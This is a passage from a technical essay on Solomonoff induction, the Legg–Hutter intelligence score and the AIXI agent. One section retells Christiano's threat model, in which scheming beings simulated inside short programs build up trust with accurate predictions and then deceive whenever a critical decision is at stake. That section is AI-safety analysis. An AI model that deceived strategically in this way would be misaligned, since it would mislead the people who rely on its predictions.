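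"Most" here depends on a mathematical notion of size, and the sequences that occur in the world need not come from the large set. Belot concludes that adopting any method of learning means making "a bet about what the world is like". A defender of simplicity can accept that and still think the bet is good.

### Whether the theorem supports simplicity at all

Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the guarantee covers every computable process, so anyone who relies on it assumes that nature is computable. Sterkenburg considers this assumption hard to evaluate.

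We can avoid the assumption by reading μ as a rival predictor instead of the true process, because the bound on total loss holds for every sequence. Then ξ does almost as well as any computable predictor, even on a sequence that no computer could produce. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, that it may fail but will work if any method does. But ξ isn't computable, so if only computable methods are available to us, we have learned only that an unavailable method would match the available ones.

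The argument for simplicity is roughly that Solomonoff's predictor favours simple hypotheses and provably converges on the truth, so favouring simple hypotheses leads to the truth. Sterkenburg objected in 2016 that changing the reference machine can turn one set of permissible weights into another. Suppose a mixture gives a quarter of its weight to a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe on an ordinary machine. On a universal machine built so that a two-bit header selects that process, the mixture counts as favouring simplicity. Every mixture with positive, lower semicomputable weights favours simplicity on some such machine, so the requirement to favour simple hypotheses excludes none of them. The argument then shows only that a predictor that assumes the world is computable will do well if the world is computable. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), which compares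 Solomonoff induction with the bias of neural networks towards simple patterns, summarises the objection in much the same way.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold by contrast that the universal prior provides a foundation for Occam's razor. They compare it with older methods such as the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to prefer any of them. The probabilities this principle assigns depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, a ball has a one-half probability of being red if the options are red and not red, but one third if they are red, blue and green. Under the universal prior, if a short program can translate one division into the other, switching between them can change a hypothesis's complexity by little more than the length of that program.

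The error bound also shows that the choice of reference machine matters little given enough data. If changing the machine adds 1,000 bits to the complexity of the true process, the bound on the total squared error rises by about 347. That is a lot over ten bits of data but very little over a billion. If the data come from a computable process, the predictions made using any two reference machines also converge with probability 1.

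I think this defence is sound as far as it goes, but it defends the wrong thing.

This defence shows that a questionable starting point does limited harm, but the perverse statistician, whose weights also stop mattering with enough data, could use it too. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that this defence conflicts with another. Defenders point to eventual agreement when critics object that the prior depends on the machine, and to computable approximations when critics object that nobody can compute the prior. But different computable approximations don't always come to agree, so anyone who uses them can no longer appeal to eventual agreement.

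### The link to ordinary Bayesian model selection

Statisticians have their own preference for simplicity, which doesn't depend on program length. A statistical model usually has adjustable parameters, such as the slope and height of a straight line. To compare models, a Bayesian statistician computes each one's evidence, which is the probability the model gives to the data, averaged over all settings of its parameters. A fourth-degree polynomial can fit more data sets than a straight line can, but most of its settings fit any particular data set badly, which lowers the average. In well-behaved models, the penalty for each parameter is about half the logarithm of the number of data points, or about 10 bits for a million data points.

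In many models, including neural networks, different parameter settings can produce identical predictions, so counting parameters overstates how flexible the model is. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for such cases, uses the learning coefficient, λ, in place of half the number of parameters.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects this kind of simplicity with Solomonoff's. For any computable model that meets certain conditions (for example, it must never give a possible observation a probability close to zero), the paper constructs a machine that turns random bits into data. The machine picks a region of the parameter space at random, according to the statistician's prior, prints a data point using the parameters at the region's centre, and narrows the region as it prints more. The regions shrink so fast that the error in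 the log probability is at most 1/t² at step t. These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the machine's probability for any data set, however long, is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's evidence.

The machine is one of those that the universal mixture includes, so dominance applies to it. With natural logarithms, and under Watanabe's conditions,

−log ξ(data) ≤ (cost of the data under the best settings) + λ log n + smaller terms

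where n is the number of data points. The length of the model's description enters only as a constant, which doesn't grow with n. If two models fit equally well and their learning coefficients are 3 and 5, then after a million data points the evidence for the first is larger by a factor of about a trillion, leaving the smaller terms aside.

So a predictor that uses ξ loses at most a constant more than a statistician who averages over the parameters of any such model. This is only an upper bound, because some other program may account for the data far better. The result doesn't make the learning coefficient a measure of Kolmogorov complexity. It also gives no new support to the weights 2^-K, because any positive weight for the machine would change only the constant and not the λ log n term. The penalty for flexibility comes from averaging over parameters, so it appears even without weighting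 by program length.

### Short programs that contain reasoners

The mixture includes this useful machine because it includes every machine, and some of the others may be harmful. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings inside short programs might try to steer the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior.

The argument has four premises. First, K ignores running time, so a short program can simulate an entire universe with simple laws, and in some such universes intelligent life will evolve. Second, some of these beings will work out that people elsewhere base important decisions on the universal prior, and will want to influence those decisions. Third, the beings can control what some short program outputs, for instance by arranging matter at a conspicuous place in their universe where a simple program would read it. Fourth, the universal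 prior gives their output at least as much weight as it gives the straightforward program for the data. The beings could then print correct predictions for years, and print something else once an important decision depended on the next few bits.

The fourth premise seems the least likely, since simulating a universe full of scheming beings looks like a roundabout way to predict a camera's output. Christiano answers by comparing what the two programs have to specify. The straightforward program needs the laws of our universe and directions to the camera in it. The simulating program needs the laws of the beings' universe and directions to where they write, but no directions to the camera, because the beings work out for themselves which data streams are worth predicting. They have to divide their output among many streams, but they can ignore those on which nothing important depends.

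As an invented example, suppose each set of laws takes 300 bits. If directions to the camera take another 200, the straightforward program is 500 bits long. If directions to the place where the beings write take 30 bits, and the beings divide their output among 2^100 streams, their predictions for this camera have the weight of a 430-bit program (300 + 30 + 100). Those predictions then start with 2^70 times the weight of the straightforward program. If directions to the camera take only 100 bits, the straightforward program instead has 2^30 times the weight of the beings' predictions. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they depend on the reference machine.

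Solomonoff's bound limits what the beings can do even if they start with more weight than the straightforward program. Suppose they give 99% probability to a bit that doesn't occur, while the straightforward program is certain of the one that does. Their relative weight falls by a factor of 100, so an initial advantage of 2^70 is gone after 11 such lies. But the bound counts every error alike, regardless of the damage it does. The beings would save their lies for the moments when an error does the most damage, so a limit on the number of errors gives little protection if a single one can do enough harm.

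Another reply is to penalise running time, since simulating a universe until it produces scheming inhabitants takes an enormous amount of computation. This would lower the weight of the beings' programs, but also of any program that predicts the camera's data by simulating our own universe from the beginning. Whether the penalty helps depends on whether faster programs can predict the data without such beings.

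One can also doubt the second premise. The universal prior is uncomputable, so no one bases decisions on it exactly, and the beings have nothing to gain unless someone uses an approximation good enough to include them. If this objection is right, the argument may be a problem only for the ideal predictor.

A more radical response is to accept the conclusion. If the universal prior gives the correct probability of each explanation, and it puts most of its weight on programs in which someone else is producing the data, then a rational predictor should expect interference. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject the prior.

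## Adding up reward across environments into one score

The weights determine how much each environment counts in the score, and a policy's value measures how well it does in each one. The value is roughly the policy's expected total reward in that environment. But an interaction may never end, so the total may be infinite, and some policies earn their reward much sooner than others.

### The value of a policy in one environment

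Legg and Hutter compare two agents. The first quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. The second explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on the weight given to later rewards.

The usual method is geometric discounting. It multiplies the reward in round i by γ^i, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, and divides the total by the sum of these factors:

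V = expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …) / (γ + γ² + γ³ + …)

A policy that earns 1 in every round then has a value of 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if a hundred rounds away. The agent plans about 1/(1 − γ) = 20 rounds ahead. With this discount, the first agent's value is 0.9 and the explorer's is 0.21. The explorer has the higher value only if γ is above 0.9983, a horizon of about 600 rounds.

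So the choice of γ determines which agent wins, and no single γ suits every task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence that didn't depend on γ.

They also considered dividing the reward in round i by i², which makes the horizon grow with the agent's age. After n rounds, the remaining weights add up to about 1/n, and about half of that falls within the next n rounds, so an agent in round 1,000 looks about 1,000 rounds ahead. People seem similar, since they rarely plan for more years than they have lived. But under this rule an agent is very impatient at the start, because the first round has 61% of the total weight, and the explorer's value is again only about 0.21.

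Legg and Hutter chose a simpler rule. They admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. No discount is then necessary, and the value of policy π in environment μ is just the expected total:

V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The cap doesn't restrict when an environment gives its rewards. The Two Coins Game must shrink its prizes to stay within the cap, but it could do so in different ways. A fast version could pay 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. A slow version could pay 1/1000 for each correct guess and end after 1,000 rounds. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, a player who always guesses one head has a value of 0.32 in both versions. A player who takes 35 rounds to notice the bias and then switches to two heads has a value of 0.63 in the slow version but still 0.32 in the fast one, because almost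 all the prize money is offered before round 35.

Both versions count towards the score, and the one with the simpler reward schedule counts for more. Even with the cap, the score therefore still depends on a choice between early and late rewards, which is now made through the weights instead of γ.

Critics objected that the real universe has no reason to respect a cap. Legg and Hutter answer that reward is an interpretation of what happens in the world, not a part of physics. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that watches the environment and hands out reward, and the cap would then be a rule for that system. They fold it into the environment to keep the model simple. (Whether a reward signal can stand in for a goal at all is another matter.)

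### The formula

The Legg–Hutter score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Υ is the Greek capital letter upsilon. E is the set of all computable environments that satisfy the cap, and μ is any one of them. K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits, 2^-K(μ) is its weight, and V(π, μ) is the value of π in μ. The agent starts every environment with an empty history, so nothing it learns in one helps it in another.

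Every value lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to at most 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. No policy scores 1, because some environments never give any reward.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits. A specialist earns full reward in the 10-bit environment and none in the other two. A generalist does fairly well in the two simpler environments and fails in the 10-bit one.

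| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.001** | **0.2375** |

The generalist's score is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.0625 × 0.6 = 0.2375, about 243 times the specialist's. With equal weights the generalist would still win, but only by 0.47 to 0.33. The specialist would win if its environment took 2 bits to describe instead of 10.

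The sum also equals the agent's expected reward in a single game of chance. A lottery picks each environment with probability 2^-K and sometimes picks none. The agent plays the chosen environment without knowing which one it is, and earns nothing if none is chosen. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves that such a mixture environment exists for a large class of scores based on average performance.

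The environment has to be drawn at random. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves that no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence. In such an environment, for every agent there is another that ignores its observations, repeats the first agent's moves from memory, and gets the same reward. Memorized moves don't work when the environment is random, because the right moves depend on which environment was drawn.

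*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* applies the same idea to agents. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to play as the specialist or the generalist scores the average of the two, about 0.119. Choosing at random between two policies therefore never scores higher than the better one.

### Ranking some simple agents

Nobody can calculate a real agent's score, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. Legg and Hutter instead reason about how some simple agents would compare, to see whether the formula ranks them sensibly.

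Legg and Hutter rank an agent that acts at random lowest, leaving aside agents that try to fail. It collects reward in environments that reward any action, but it exploits no pattern, however simple. Deep Blue does extremely well at chess and badly almost everywhere else. If the shortest program describing the chess environment took 500 bits, perfect play would add about 3 × 10^-151 to Deep Blue's score.

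The next agent keeps a table of the average reward that followed each pair of observation and action. In 90% of rounds it picks the action with the highest average for the current observation, and in the rest it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in many environments, so Legg and Hutter place it above Deep Blue.

This agent still can't learn some simple patterns. In one environment, there are two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. The agent gets a reward of 2^-k in round k if its action differs from the one before. The best policy is to alternate, but its table can't record that down is rewarded after up, and up after down. An agent whose table also covers the last two actions, observations and rewards can learn this, along with everything the simpler agent can, so it should score higher.

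An agent needs more than memory in an environment modelled on a playground slide. At the bottom in round k, it can rest and earn 2^-(k+4), or climb and earn nothing. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round whatever it does, and earns 2^-(k+1). In units of 2^-k, climbing and sliding earns 0.5 over the two rounds, while resting twice earns 1/16 + 1/32, or about 0.094. An agent that looks only at the next reward prefers to rest, because climbing earns nothing in that round. An agent that adds up its estimates for the next two rounds climbs.

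The formula defines each policy's reward on the slide exactly, so one can check how much looking ahead is worth. These are the expected totals from round k onwards, in the same units, for an agent that starts at the bottom:

| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always rest | 0.125 |
| Rest 95% of the time, climb 5% | 0.16 |
| Choose at random | 0.45 |
| Climb 95% of the time, rest 5% | 0.65 |
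| Always climb | 0.67 |

The second row describes the agent with memory once it has learned the rewards for resting and climbing, because one in twenty of its moves is still a random climb. It gets about a third of the random agent's reward, so learning can make an agent do worse in a simple environment. Legg and Hutter's claim that the learners outscore the random agent depends on other cases outweighing ones like this. That is plausible, but they argue for it only informally.

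The rewards in both examples also halve every round, so the first ten rounds account for 99.9% of the total, and a slow learner would gain almost nothing. Rewards that shrank more slowly would show the differences between the agents better.

Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to establish which of two more complicated agents has the higher score. The exception is AIXI, which has the highest score by construction.

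### Why the formula takes an average

If we scored each policy by its worst result in any computable environment, instead of adding up its rewards across environments, every policy would score zero. This is because one of those environments gives zero reward whatever the agent does.

Leaving that environment out wouldn't help, because another might give reward only if the agent's first 100 moves spell a password. A policy with fixed moves gets no reward for almost every password. A policy that guesses at random succeeds with probability 2^-100, and passwords can be arbitrarily long, so the worst case is again zero.

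Worst-case reasoning is more useful over a smaller set of possibilities. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the buyer knows only that between 30% and 70% of the balls are red. A Bayesian must settle on a single probability, and someone who settles on 50% will pay up to $50. A buyer who considers the worst case will pay at most $30, and also at most $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is not red. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes this as a more general decision theory, in which a set of probability distributions replaces a single one. The set, called a credal set, must be closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members. One reason to use credal sets is that people often prefer bets with known odds, even when a symmetrical prior would make bets with unknown odds just as good.

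Infra-Bayesian decision theory extends this to agents that act and learn. According to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, it developed from Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment. Each hypothesis is a set of environments instead of a single one, and the agent has no probabilities for the members of a set. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains that the agent picks the policy with the best worst case because the true environment could be any environment in the set, even the worst. But the agent still has a prior over the hypotheses, so one hopeless hypothesis doesn't make all policies equal.

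For example, a hypothesis might be that a coin's chance of heads is at least 60% on every toss, without specifying how the chance varies. An agent that accepts it can bet on heads and expect to win at least 60% of the time, even if the exact chances follow no computable rule. The universal prior has no comparable hypothesis, because each of its environments specifies the exact chance of heads on every toss.

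The drawback is a lower standard of success. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies learners that repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. It requires a learner to do as well as the worst case under the true hypothesis, and notes that this is easier than matching the best choice in hindsight. A learner could meet that standard for the coin by winning 60% of its bets, even if someone who knew the exact chances would win 90%. Someone also has to choose the hypotheses and the prior over them, so the problem of justifying the weights remains.

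Alexander proposes voting instead. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more in it, and the margin doesn't matter. Alexander's reason is that margins are arbitrary, because for every environment there is another that is identical except that all its rewards are 10,000 times larger. (Legg and Hutter's cap limits this, but one can still shrink the rewards.)

Voting has an advantage when agents form teams. Suppose environments come in two kinds with equal total weight. Two ordinary agents earn 0.5 in both kinds. One lopsided agent earns 1 in the first kind and 0.4 in the second, and another does the reverse, so each averages 0.7. Each pair forms a team that uses the first observation to pick which member plays. If the lopsided team always picks the wrong member, it earns 0.4 everywhere and loses to the ordinary team, although both its members have higher averages. Alexander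 proves that under the voting rule, a team always wins if each of its members beats their counterpart on the other team.

But there are infinitely many environments, so counting their votes doesn't settle the result. The voting rule needs a list of which sets of environments are large enough to win. Logicians have proved that suitable lists exist in which no single environment determines the result. They have also proved that nobody can write one down, whereas an average has a definite formula.

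### Do the simplest environments decide everything?

Alexander also objects that the score favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, raises a similar worry and adds that a very intelligent being might do worse than a less intelligent one on very easy problems. Halmes reports two remedies. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set a minimum complexity for the environments. Another approach defines intelligence as the highest complexity at which an agent still does significantly better or worse than chance.

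Simple environments can be hard. For example, a short program can reward an agent for each binary digit of π it predicts correctly, and an agent that guesses at random gets only about half of them right.

Complex environments also count for more together than they do one at a time. Consider an environment that shows the agent a string of n bits and pays 1 if the agent types it back. Its program has to contain the string, about 2 log₂ n bits to mark the string's length, and c bits of instructions that are the same for every string. There are 2^n such strings, so these environments together weigh at least

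2^n × 2^-(n + 2 log₂ n + c) = 2^-c / n²

For strings of 1,000 bits, the environments' combined weight is a millionth of 2^-c, while each environment on its own may weigh only about 2^-1000 of that. An agent that has learned to copy earns full reward in all of them. So Alexander's objection is right about skill at one complex task, which adds practically nothing to the score, but a skill that works across a family of complex tasks can still add something.

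*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests changing which environments count as simple by measuring complexity relative to knowledge of the world. If the programs could read from an encyclopedia that didn't count toward their length, a game described in it would need only a short program that pointed to the right page. This would bring the score closer to what people mean by intelligence, but somebody would have to choose the encyclopedia, and the score would no longer be independent of human culture.

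### Lookup tables and wasted computation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It behaves like a thinking person but seems to have no intelligence of its own. Block's example is also an objection to the Legg–Hutter score, which depends only on behaviour.

If there are finitely many possible percepts, a finite table can come as close as one likes to any policy's score, which makes the objection even stronger. A finite number of environments have nearly all the weight, and the cap means that nearly all the expected reward in each of them arrives within some finite number of rounds. A finite table can cover every history up to that point. The table would be extremely large. With only two possible percepts per round, it would need 2^100, or about 10^30, entries for round 100 alone.

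Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how an agent works. If a gigantic table succeeds in a huge range of environments, it has the ability they set out to measure. Likewise, they consider understanding and consciousness relevant only if they measurably affect performance. Others think a test should also consider how the agent works. David Dowe, for example, argued that it should require a compressed representation of the subject matter, which a table lacks.

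The reply works if the score measures what a system can do. It is less convincing if "intelligent" also describes how a system arrives at its answers. Somebody or something had to work out the table's entries, and one could reasonably say that the intelligence was in that work.

Several well-known definitions of intelligence also require efficiency. Ray Kurzweil's, for instance, requires making the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They are superfluous if every real agent has limited resources anyway, and wrong if they would count a machine as less intelligent merely for using more. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain wouldn't make it more intelligent than the human.

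The example of the rat is persuasive about brain size, but not about time. In the formal model, the environment waits as long as the agent takes to act, so a program that needs a million years for each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second. Only the faster program would be useful in a real emergency. Time limits may be unavoidable in reality, but the formula doesn't include them, and adding them would change the score.

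The formula does favor efficient learning. An agent that needs fewer rounds to learn which actions are rewarded will collect more of the capped reward, as the player who noticed the biased coins did in the slow version of the game.

### Punishments and negative scores

With rewards between 0 and 1, even an agent that always takes the same action has a positive score, because some environments reward it by luck. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) also allow negative rewards, with expected totals between −1 and 1, and ask when the positive and negative rewards an agent gets by luck cancel out.

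Every environment has a dual, in which all rewards have the opposite sign. Every agent also has a dual, which reacts to each history as the original would if the rewards in it had the opposite sign. When the dual agent plays in the dual environment, the two sign changes cancel, so it makes the same moves as the original agent in the original environment, but each reward it receives has the opposite sign. If the original agent's value was 0.6, the dual agent's value in the dual environment is −0.6.

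Suppose every environment is exactly as complex as its dual. Each term in the original agent's score then has a matching term in the dual agent's score, with the same weight and the opposite sign, so the dual agent's score is the negative of the original's. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be zero.

This gives the scale a natural zero point and changes the earlier ranking. The random agent now scores exactly zero, and so does Deep Blue if it plays to win whether or not winning is rewarded. It gains reward at chess but loses the same amount at an equally weighted game that penalizes each win as much as chess rewards it. To score above zero, an agent has to take into account what its environment rewards.

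Ordinary reference machines don't give an environment and its dual equal weight. Alexander and Hutter show how to build one that does, by starting every program with an extra bit that determines whether to reverse the rewards. Without this symmetry, an environment that gives every agent the maximum reward could have enough weight to make every agent's score positive.

An agent with a very negative score is as good at finding punishment as its dual is at finding reward, much as someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test must know the right answers. One could therefore use the size of the score and ignore its sign. Alexander and Hutter regard both the signed and unsigned scores as valid. The first measures performance, and the second measures the ability to push reward consistently in either direction.

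Punishments also make attitudes to risk matter. Alexander compares an agent with a copy that stops as soon as it has earned a total of 1, in environments where stopping is safe. If rewards are never negative, the original never does worse than the copy. With punishments, the original may go on to lose what it has earned, so which of the two is more intelligent depends on how much one dislikes losses. Taking an average decides between them by giving a possible loss the same weight as an equally likely gain of the same size.

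### A scale for human-level AI and beyond

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the score as a theoretical definition that can't evaluate real agents directly, but then estimates it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, use the score more loosely to give some formal grounding to the idea that machine intelligence is a continuum.

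The paper marks three points on this continuum. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) does better than large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of interest to people. As an illustration, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Programs such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at Go, don't qualify as ASI. The third point, AIXI, is at the far end of the continuum.

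A more specialised program can still beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI is certain to score higher only as the set of tasks grows towards all computable ones. A fair comparison must also account for experience, because AIXI starts with no data, while a trained language model has already learned from a vast amount of text. Genewein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing AIXI with the model's architecture and training method, or giving AIXI the same data first.

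They also address the worry that the class of all computable tasks is too broad for comparisons with people. One could limit the class to tasks that interest people now or will in the future, or, more gently, give those tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees proved for AIXI. In any case, they call their use of the score "not literal".

That qualification matters because their definitions of AGI and ASI refer to human tasks, while the score gives most weight to environments with short programs. A system could outperform every human expert at medicine, law and engineering and still not have a higher Legg–Hutter score than a person. The human score is also unknown. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but point out that much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. They suggest that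 people may not score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms, and that finding out would require experiments.

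## AIXI, the agent that maximises the score

AIXI is the policy with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. A short calculation reduces the problem of comparing every policy across infinitely many environments to the familiar one of planning in a single environment, the universal mixture ξ, whose probabilities are known.

### The score is the value in the mixture

A policy's value in an environment is the average total reward over all possible histories up to the last round, with each history weighted by its probability. A history includes its rewards, so its total reward is the same in every environment and only its probability differs.

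The mixture's probability for a history is the weighted sum of the environments' probabilities, and as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes, this holds whatever policy chooses the actions. So for any policy π, writing w(ν) for the weight 2^-K(ν),

V(π, ξ) = sum over histories of (total reward) × (sum over ν of w(ν) × probability under ν and π)

= sum over ν of w(ν) × V(π, ν)

= Υ(π)

The second line adds up the same terms in a different order, first within each environment and then across environments. The identity holds only if both sides use the same environments and weights. Hutter's AIXI averages over the slightly larger class of semimeasures, so strictly it maximises a score defined over that class.

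Ranking agents by score therefore means ranking them by expected reward under the universal prior. An expected-utility maximiser with that prior would follow the top-scoring policy.

### Reading the equation

Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes AIXI in one line. In round k of a lifetime of m rounds, the agent's action is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^-length(q)

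Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and "arg max" means the action that gives the largest result. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

The innermost sum runs over the programs q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, make the reference machine print exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The percepts before round k are the agent's actual past, so a program that gets any of them wrong is excluded. The later percepts are one possible future. Each remaining program contributes 2^-length, and the sum of these contributions is the weight of that future. A random environment such as the coin game is represented by many deterministic programs, each with its own sequence of tosses.

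The square bracket is the reward this future would bring from now on. For each possible last action, the agent multiplies this reward by the weight and adds up the results over the possible last percepts to get an average. It picks the action with the highest average. It then steps back one round, averages over the percepts of round m − 1, picks the best action there, and repeats this until it reaches the present.

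The averages and maxima have to alternate. If the agent worked outward by taking all the averages first and then all the maxima, it would commit to a fixed list of actions and could not react to what it saw. In the opposite order, it would choose each action as though it already knew every future percept. Chess programs similarly alternate between their own best move and the opponent's best reply.

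The equation doesn't divide by the total weight of the remaining programs, because that wouldn't change which action comes out best.

Ordinary reinforcement-learning methods often group situations into states and learn what to do in each state by returning to it. AIXI treats its whole history as its situation, so no situation ever recurs. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, considers an agent that exchanges about 65,000 bits with its environment in each round and runs for about four billion rounds. Such an agent could try only a tiny fraction of the 2^65,536 possible exchanges, so a table of past rewards would be of little use to it. Experience in one situation helps AIXI in the next only by changing which programs remain consistent with its history.

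### An example with two environments

Suppose there are only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after dividing by the total. In each round the agent goes left or right. Left always pays 0.5. Right always pays 0 in the 3-bit environment and 1 in the 5-bit environment. (Dividing every reward by m would satisfy Legg and Hutter's cap without affecting the comparison.)

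| Policy over m rounds | 3-bit environment | 5-bit environment | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5m | 0.5m | 0.5m |
| Always right | 0 | m | 0.2m |
| Right once, then the better action | 0.5(m − 1) | m | 0.6m − 0.4 |

Trying right once is better than always going left only if m is greater than 4. With four rounds, both policies earn 2 on average.

With five rounds, the equation gives going right a value of 0.8 × (0 + 2) + 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 2.6. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 and no new information, so the agent then faces the four-round problem, which is worth 2, for a total of 2.5. AIXI therefore goes right. In a longer life, delaying the trial by one round lowers the expected total reward by 0.1, so AIXI tries right in the first round or never.

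One trial settles which environment the agent is in. If right gives a reward of 1, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.8 × 0 = 0 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and after rescaling, the 5-bit environment has probability 1. If right gives a reward of 0, the 3-bit environment has probability 1.

The agent learns more gradually when payments are noisy. Suppose going right pays 1 with probability 0.1 in the 3-bit environment and 0.9 in the 5-bit one, and otherwise pays nothing. After one payment the weights are 0.08 and 0.18, which rescale to about 0.31 and 0.69. The agent then expects going right to pay about 0.65 in the next round, so it goes right again.

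AIXI explores without needing a curiosity bonus. It explores when the information is likely to bring in more reward than it loses by exploring, and, as Genewein and colleagues point out, it stops once it is certain enough. Suppose a third action gave no reward and showed a new random picture each time. An agent with a novelty bonus might keep choosing it, but AIXI would never do so in this example.

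### The highest average, but not the best result everywhere

By definition, no policy earns more than AIXI on average under this prior, but other policies can earn more in a particular environment. Over 100 rounds of the original game, AIXI earns 49.5 in the 3-bit environment, where a policy that always goes left earns 50. Over three rounds, it never tries right, so it earns 1.5 in the 5-bit environment, where it could have earned 3.

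Sometimes no policy can do best in every environment. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action sends the agent either to heaven, where it gets a reward of 1 in every later round, or to hell, where it gets none. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, AIXI takes the action that leads to heaven in the likelier environment, so it gets no reward in the other. In prediction, a wrong guess doesn't change the sequence, so Solomonoff's predictor can come close to one that knows how the sequence is generated in every computable case.

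Hutter's claims for AIXI became more cautious after 2000. In April of that year, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* reported strong arguments that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In December, Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* argued that it "behaves optimal in any computable environment". The heaven and hell environments refute that claim if it means earning the most reward in every environment. By 2003, the main claim was an expectation that no other program could learn significantly faster in general. In 2009, Hutter wrote that a convincing notion of optimality was still missing and that "victory cannot be claimed yet".

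Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. This includes a policy that always goes left, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies.

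### Prediction, games and optimisation

Many problems that researchers usually treat separately can be described as environments, which makes them special cases of AIXI's problem. Hutter works through several of them.

For prediction, the agent's action is a guess at the next bit, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. Since the guess doesn't affect the sequence, the agent has no reason to give up reward now for information later. If it knew the true probabilities, it could pick the more likely bit each time, but AIXI doesn't know them. For a version of AIXI that looks one round ahead, Hutter proved only that it makes at most roughly 2^K errors on a computable sequence of complexity K, while the limit for Solomonoff's predictor is about K. For an endless sequence with a complexity of 20 bits, the limits are about a million errors for AIXI and 20 for Solomonoff's predictor. AIXI's limit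 is weaker because the proof shows only that each error eliminates at least one program, whereas each error by Solomonoff's predictor eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. Hutter suspected that AIXI does much better than this limit.

In a game, the environment consists of the opponent and a referee who gives a reward at the end. An agent that knew the rules would play the minimax strategy against a perfect opponent, picking the move with the best guaranteed result. It could do better against an opponent who makes mistakes by exploiting them. AIXI also has to learn the rules, and the result of a single game arrives too late to be useful, so it needs a series of games.

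Hutter informally describes how AIXI might learn chess. At first it makes many illegal moves, each of which loses the game at once, so it soon learns which moves are legal. It then learns to delay defeat for longer and longer. Eventually it wins by luck, or guesses that since being checkmated is bad, checkmating its opponent might be good. Nobody has proved how many games this would take. Hutter reported in 2012 that approximations of AIXI had learned simpler games, including tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man, by trial and error without being given the rules.

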